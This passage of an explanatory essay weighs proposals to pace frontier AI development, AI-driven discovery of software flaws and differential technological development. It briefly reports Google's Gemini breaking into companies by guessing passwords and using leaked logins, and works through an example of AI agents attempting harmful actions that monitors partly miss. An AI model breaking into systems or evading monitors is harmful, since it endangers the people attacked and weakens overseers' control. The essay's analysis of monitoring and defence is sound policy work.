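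Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Some critics consider these measures small compared with the problem. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day rule, if Anthropic always followed it, would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is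 offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop.

Others doubt that the delay means much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Anthropic had also listed a delay of more than a month among the business risks in its October filing for investors.

None of these people needs to dispute OpenAI's figures. They differ in what they add to them:

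| | What they want | What they add to the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Limits until monitoring improves | Monitoring won't keep pace by itself |
| Amodei | Slower development without a stop | The benefits are great and safe AI is possible |
| Lifland | A pause, then an international deal | Making superintelligent AI safe will take many years |
| Häggström | A stop | Nobody knows where the danger begins |
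| The Blaze | Safer systems, with no government speed limit | Earlier warnings failed, and government control is a danger too |

Most of the added premises are partly factual, so evidence could strengthen or weaken them. For example, a reliable way of checking a model's aims would weaken Lifland's case for a long pause. But the Blaze's writer and Lifland might still disagree about how much freedom to build is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk, and extending a loss curve wouldn't settle that disagreement.

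### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security shows how the same ability can be good or bad depending on the circumstances. METR found a sharp rise in disclosed flaws in the networking tools cURL and OpenSSL in 2026, and most of the extra reports had some sign of AI involvement. If the number of recorded flaws in all software doubled in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers still exploited 1% of them, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

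Even if attackers exploit a steady 1% of flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the total doubles, from 500 in the first year to 1,000 in the second.

Fixes can also lag behind reports. For example, software maintainers might have fixed only 200 (4%) of the 5,000 flaws an AI company has reported to them. Some of the rest may be minor or recently reported, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and a volunteer who gets 50 reports in a week can't fix them all.

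A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose a program has a serious flaw. At first, defenders would find it on day 100 and need 60 days to write a fix and get users to install it, and attackers would find it on day 200. Then AI halves the time that searching takes:

| | Defenders find it | Users have the fix | Attackers find it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 100 | Day 160 | Day 200 | Safe by 40 days |
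| Only defenders have AI | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 200 | Safe by 90 days |
| Both have AI | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 100 | Exposed for 10 days |
| Both have AI, and fixing takes half as long | Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 100 | Safe by 20 days |

In the last three rows, the AI is equally good at finding flaws. When both sides have it, users end up worse off than before because fixing hasn't sped up, even though defenders still find the flaw first. Real cases can be worse, since attackers may learn about the flaw from a published fix and then attack everyone who hasn't installed it.

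Anthropic's systems are closer to the favourable rows. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security during the training delay and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues. A company can do this when it controls both the search and the repairs, but the maintainers of a free program don't control how many reports other people's AI systems send them.

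Counts of software flaws also miss some kinds of attack. According to KTVU, Google's Gemini got into one company by guessing passwords and into two others with login details it found in a public repository. Finding more flaws wouldn't have stopped either method.

A rise in recorded software flaws can be good evidence that AI has become better at finding them, but poor evidence about whether users are safer. AI may eventually make users safer, because each program has a finite number of flaws and developers could use AI to remove most of them before release. Until then, users' safety depends on who has the best models and how quickly users receive repairs.

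### Judging the order instead of the speed

In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons as late as possible. The order matters a great deal even if both will arrive eventually.

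Later writers have developed the idea further. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, protect people from its effects, or replace it. For instance, a vaccine protects people from an engineered virus, and solar panels replace coal. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2023 for accelerating defensive technologies, and called this "d/acc". He is more enthusiastic about fast technological progress than many people who worry about AI, and more wary of letting governments decide what to slow down.

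Several AI developers now talk in similar terms. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow AI so that alignment research and "societal structures" could keep up. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (manton, 2026) quotes the passage with some suspicion about the company's motives. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said that developers might have to limit the pace to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both statements are about how fast AI improves relative to defences, so neither would be a reason to slow down if defences improved fast enough.

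By this standard, Lifland's figure of two to three days is not enough to judge Anthropic's delay. If the company used those six weeks to fix 18,000 security issues that would otherwise have waited, safety work may have gained more time than capabilities work lost. The delay achieved very little if the company would have fixed them anyway.

It is often hard to tell in advance which technologies are protective. A program that finds software flaws can be used to fix them or to exploit them, and a model that is good at alignment research will probably be good at capabilities research too. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts work on alignment and safety, and as Tech Trenches observes, the company itself decides which work qualifies. People can also disagree about what counts as a danger. Differential development therefore still needs a standard of value, though perhaps a less controversial one than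 judging AI as a whole would require, since almost everybody wants protections to arrive before the dangers they guard against.

Judging whether more capability is good in general requires data that a single rising or falling curve can't provide. For software, someone would have to track how many serious flaws defenders and attackers find, and how long most users take to install each fix. For AI models, they would have to track capability alongside the share of harmful actions that monitors catch.

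Anyone judging whether more capability is good would need the number of harmful actions as well as the rates. Suppose agents do a million tasks in a year and attempt ten harmful actions, and monitors catch 90% of them, so one gets through. A year later the monitors catch 95%, but the agents do ten million tasks. At the same rate, they attempt 100 harmful actions, and five get through. A chart of the monitors' success rate would show an improvement even though five times as many harmful actions got through.

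Researchers could collect such figures by planting known flaws in software and misbehaviour in test runs, then timing how long people and programs take to find and fix them. Pachocki has published OpenAI's losses for models going back to GPT-3.5, but no matching series on how well the company can monitor those models. Developers would need such a series to know when they had reached the milestone he proposes.
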